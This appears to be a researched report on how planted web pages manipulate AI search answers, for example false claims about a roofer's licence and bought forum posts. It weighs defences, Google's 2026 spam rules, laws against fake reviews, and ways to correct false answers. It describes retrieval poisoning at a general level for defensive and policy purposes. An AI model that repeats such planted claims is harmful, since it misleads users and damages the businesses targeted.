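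Choosing documents that differed in content let in slightly fewer planted documents than balancing did, but it left a larger bias when the planted documents took the "against" side. Two documents can make different arguments and still support the same side. The number of planted documents that get through is therefore an incomplete measure of how well a defence works.

Balancing also adds little computing time. Classifying 20 documents took 89 milliseconds on a graphics processor, about 1.5% of the time needed to write an answer. When no documents had been planted, balancing raised the answers' score for coverage of arguments, as rated by another model, from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5 and hardly changed accuracy.

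However, the method is for debates, and whether a roofer has lost a licence is a question of fact. Reserving two places for pages that say the licence was lost would guarantee that a planted claim appears in the answer. The tests also covered only English, with one search method and AI-written documents.

### A lone false page and a lone true one

A rule requiring two independent sources for a claim would have kept the invented hot-dog contest out of AI answers. It would also block a support group's page about a rare disease, a village's notice about a closed road and a small firm's opening hours, if nobody else had published the same information. Liu and colleagues warn that limits on individual websites may also hurt answers to narrow questions that depend on a specialised source.

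Such a rule can even favour the manipulator, because a rival can pay about $1 for a post that looks like a second, independent source, while an honest roofer cannot easily get a newspaper or a stranger to confirm that the firm still has its licence. To detect the bought post, the AI system would have to check whether its sources are independent, not just whether they are on different websites.

Manipulation is also probably rare among the many pages that are the only source on something. Suppose 10,000 narrow questions each have one relevant page, and 100 of those pages are planted. These are invented figures, but they show how the errors add up:

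| Rule | False pages blocked | True pages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Never rely on a single page | 100 | 9,900 |
| Use a detector that catches 90% of planted pages and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones | 90 | 495 |

True pages make up 85% of those the detector blocks. A detector that looks accurate in a laboratory test where half the pages are planted could therefore do more harm than good on the open web.

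An AI system could require stronger evidence for more damaging claims. It could accept a firm's own website for its opening hours, but look for a court record or licensing notice before reporting that the firm cheats its customers. This would protect people from the most damaging lies, but it would also make it harder for the first honest customer to warn others, because true accusations often start with one person too.

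AI systems can also tell users when the evidence is weak. Liu and colleagues suggest flagging answers whose sources are unusually new, come from few websites, or are on sites where anyone can post. For example, an answer could state that the only source for an accusation is a week-old post by an unknown author. This makes false pages less convincing without removing true ones. The researchers did not test whether readers pay attention to such warnings.

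Declining to answer is safer still, and models can already do it. Before Guerra and colleagues published any pages, ChatGPT rejected most of the invented claims they asked about. Declining is harder once a system has found a page that seems to answer the question, and a company whose system declines too often may lose users to competitors.

### What companies changed in 2026

Google changed the wording of its spam rules after the BBC's hot-dog experiment. PPC Land's *google spam policies now officially cover ai overviews and ai mode* (2026) dates the change to 15 May and explains that it applied existing rules to AI answers without adding new ones. Google said it had already been enforcing them, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*.

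Google now counts attempts to manipulate its AI answers as spam, and sites that break its rules may rank lower or disappear from results. The rules ban hidden text, exploiting the reputations of expired domains, and publishing large numbers of pages that add little for readers. They also ban scams, including pages that intentionally give false information about a business, which in principle covers a planted page about a roofer.

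It is less clear how Google would find a planted page. Mass-produced pages leave patterns that a single article about one firm does not. Google also generally presumes that a new page is as good as the rest of its website, which may help explain why planted pages on established sites did so well with Gemini. In *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, Southern (2026) reports on a Cornell Tech paper showing that Google's spam policy is hard to enforce at the source, because a paid recommendation on a forum can read exactly like a customer's.

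Google has been enforcing its rules more often. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Search Spam Updates Use AI To Find AI Spam* that Google, at an event in Europe, attributed the number of spam updates in 2026 to the growth in new content and said it was using AI to catch more spam. Montti (2026) reports in *Google Signals A Wider Crackdown On UGC SEO Spam* that Google expanded its guidelines in October to cover a new category of spam in user-generated content.

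*Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (2026) describes a setting, available worldwide since 31 August, that lets websites opt out of Google's AI answers without affecting their position in ordinary search. A forum overrun by marketers could use it to become a less attractive target. But if reliable sites leave, planted pages will face less competition. The setting also doesn't help a roofer harmed by a page on someone else's site.

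Other companies have made fewer specific commitments. Liu and colleagues reported their findings to the developers of all ten AI search systems they tested. The developers of six, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's, acknowledged the report and indicated they would consider it in future improvements. This doesn't show that any of them changed how their systems choose sources.

### Lists that recommend the competition

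The best repeated measurement of lists in which companies rank themselves first comes from Lily Ray's *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*. It examined Google's AI overviews for 100 questions about the best business software on three dates between April and June 2026. About 80 of the questions produced an overview. The overviews cited these self-promotional lists 323 times, but in 224 of those cases (69%) they did not recommend the company that published the list.

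When a company published a list that ranked its own product first, AI systems often recommended its competitors instead. One company ranked itself first in a list of help-desk software and also praised three larger rivals. Google recommended all three rivals, cited the list in support of one of them, and left out the company that wrote it.

Ray concludes that Google changed how it treats these lists, but the spring figures cannot establish this without an earlier baseline, because a little-known company might always have had trouble getting recommended. The October figures are more informative. The share of answers that cited a self-promotional list but left out its publisher had risen to 83%, and citations of such lists had fallen by 38%, according to *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026).

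These results suggest that the tactic became less effective on Google, but they don't show why, because Google released four spam updates in 2026 and made many other changes. Ray also advises companies that have lost search traffic, which gives her a commercial interest in warning about penalties. The results may not hold for a question about roofers in a small town, which, unlike one about the best business software, doesn't have dozens of well-known answers.

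Sites that rely on these lists appear to risk severe penalties. Ray found that more than 40 sites using them heavily began losing search traffic around 20 January, and many later lost traffic across the whole site. Most had also used other questionable tactics, such as mass-producing pages with AI, so the lists may not have been the only cause. The risk of such a loss deters a company with a valuable website, but not someone who has just bought a domain for $11.

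The brands that Google did recommend tended to have many more links and mentions on other websites. Relying on these signals makes self-promotion less effective, but it also puts good new firms at a disadvantage, because a firm that nobody has written about looks much like an untrustworthy one. The same trade-off applies to lone pages.

### Laws against fake reviews and hidden advertising

Most commercial manipulation of AI answers was already illegal if it involved lying. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule in force since October 2024 bans businesses from writing, selling or buying fake reviews, including AI-written ones. It also bans a business from passing off a review site it controls as independent. Penalties can exceed $50,000 per violation. A one-in-a-thousand chance of paying such a penalty would add an expected cost of $50 for a buyer of fake reviews, more than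 three times the package's $14 price.

A made-up news article about a rival may not count as a review, but American law also lets a firm sue a competitor that makes false claims about the firm's services in advertising. Proving who wrote the article is harder.

The European Union bans fake consumer reviews and paid articles that hide their sponsor. These rules depend on disclosure, which an AI system can remove. A page may clearly disclose that a company paid for it, as the law requires, but an AI answer can repeat the page's praise without mentioning the sponsor. The reader then knows no more about the sponsorship than if the advertiser had broken the rule.

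The EU's Digital Services Act places wider duties on the largest search engines, which now include ChatGPT's search function. Their providers must assess and reduce systemic risks, such as risks to elections and consumer protection, and can be fined up to 6% of worldwide turnover. A large campaign of planted political pages could plausibly qualify as a systemic risk. Thousands of lies about individual roofers might too, but a single one almost certainly would not.

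European rules can also weaken a defence against manipulation. Google may penalise pages that outsiders place on a respected site mainly to benefit from its reputation. In the European Economic Area, it doesn't apply that penalty but may rank the pages separately from the rest of the site. This better protects publishers from Google's decisions, but may make the tactic slightly more useful to manipulators.

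China also had laws against much of what its broadcasters exposed in March 2026. Its competition law bans false promotion and covers businesses that organise fake reviews for others, so sellers of GEO services can be liable as well as their clients. Separate rules require labels on AI-generated content. But the trade continued after the broadcast, and some sellers described their services in more respectable terms. This suggests that sellers still thought the risk of punishment was low.

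These laws mostly concern commerce. A page of false claims about a council candidate may break defamation or election law, but a misleading selection of facts is usually legal political speech.

### Getting a false answer corrected

A false claim can remain in several places at once, and each requires a different request:

| Where the claim is | Whom the target can ask | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
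| The original page | The author or the website | The author may be anonymous, and American law generally protects websites from liability for users' posts |
| Search results | The search engine, ideally with a court order | Copies may remain on other sites |
| The AI answer | The AI company, through its feedback or legal forms | A correction may fix one wording of the question and miss others |
| A trained model | The model's developer | The developer can block an answer but cannot simply delete what the model learned |

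Removing the original page is usually the best place to start, since AI systems may otherwise find it again. In the EU, websites that host users' posts must provide a way to report illegal content and can become liable if they ignore a valid report. But even a cooperative author may not be able to remove a post. When Liu and colleagues wanted to remove the 13 posts they had bought, they could only ask the seller and the websites to delete them, because they did not control the accounts.

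Anyone can report spam to Google, which uses the reports to improve its detection systems but does not promise a decision on each one. Google can also demote an entire site after it receives a significant volume of valid complaints, including complaints about defamation. That helps against a site that attacks many people, but one roofer's complaint is unlikely to be enough.

The author of a false claim and any business that paid for it are the clearest targets for a lawsuit. The AI company's liability is less certain. A German court has treated Google's AI summary as Google's own statement, while American courts have not settled whether the law that protects websites from liability for users' posts also covers AI-written answers. In the EU, people can also demand that inaccurate personal data about them be corrected. That right can help a candidate or someone who trades under their own name,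 but not a company.

Whatever route the target chooses, a useful record includes the exact question, the date, the full answer and a saved copy of each cited page. Evidence disappears quickly, and the same question may get a different answer the next day.

### Whether small organisations can watch for themselves

A small firm can look for false claims about itself more cheaply than a large one. If a claim appears in a fraction *p* of answers, the number of answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is:

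*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

| Share of answers with the claim | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A lie that dominates answers about an obscure firm is therefore easy to spot, but detecting one that appears only occasionally in answers about a national brand requires software. The formula assumes independent answers, and a system asked the same question nine times in one afternoon would probably draw on the same pages each time. It is better to use several systems and spread the questions over a few days.

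This might take half an hour a month, or $150 a year at $25 an hour, compared with $280 for the cheapest service with monitoring that Liu and colleagues found. Paid software makes more sense for a firm that wants to measure small changes in how often AI systems recommend it, because that requires hundreds of answers.

The weakness is that the firm has to ask the right question. A general question about its reliability may not bring up a planted claim about its licence. Adding words such as "complaints", "lawsuit" and "licence" to the firm's name would cover the most likely accusations, but the firm cannot guess every rumour.

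Firms can also publish answers to likely questions before anyone else does. A roofer could put up a page with its licence number, insurance details and a link to the official register. An AI system could then check a rival's page against the roofer's, instead of having only the rival's page to draw on.

An official source would be more convincing, because neither the roofer nor the rival can edit it. Many licence registers are databases behind a search form, which web crawlers generally cannot fill in. If licensing boards gave each firm its own public page, even a small roofer would have a second, independent source. A trade association could ask the monthly questions for all its members, so that firms without the time or knowledge to check AI search themselves would still hear about a false claim before their customers did.
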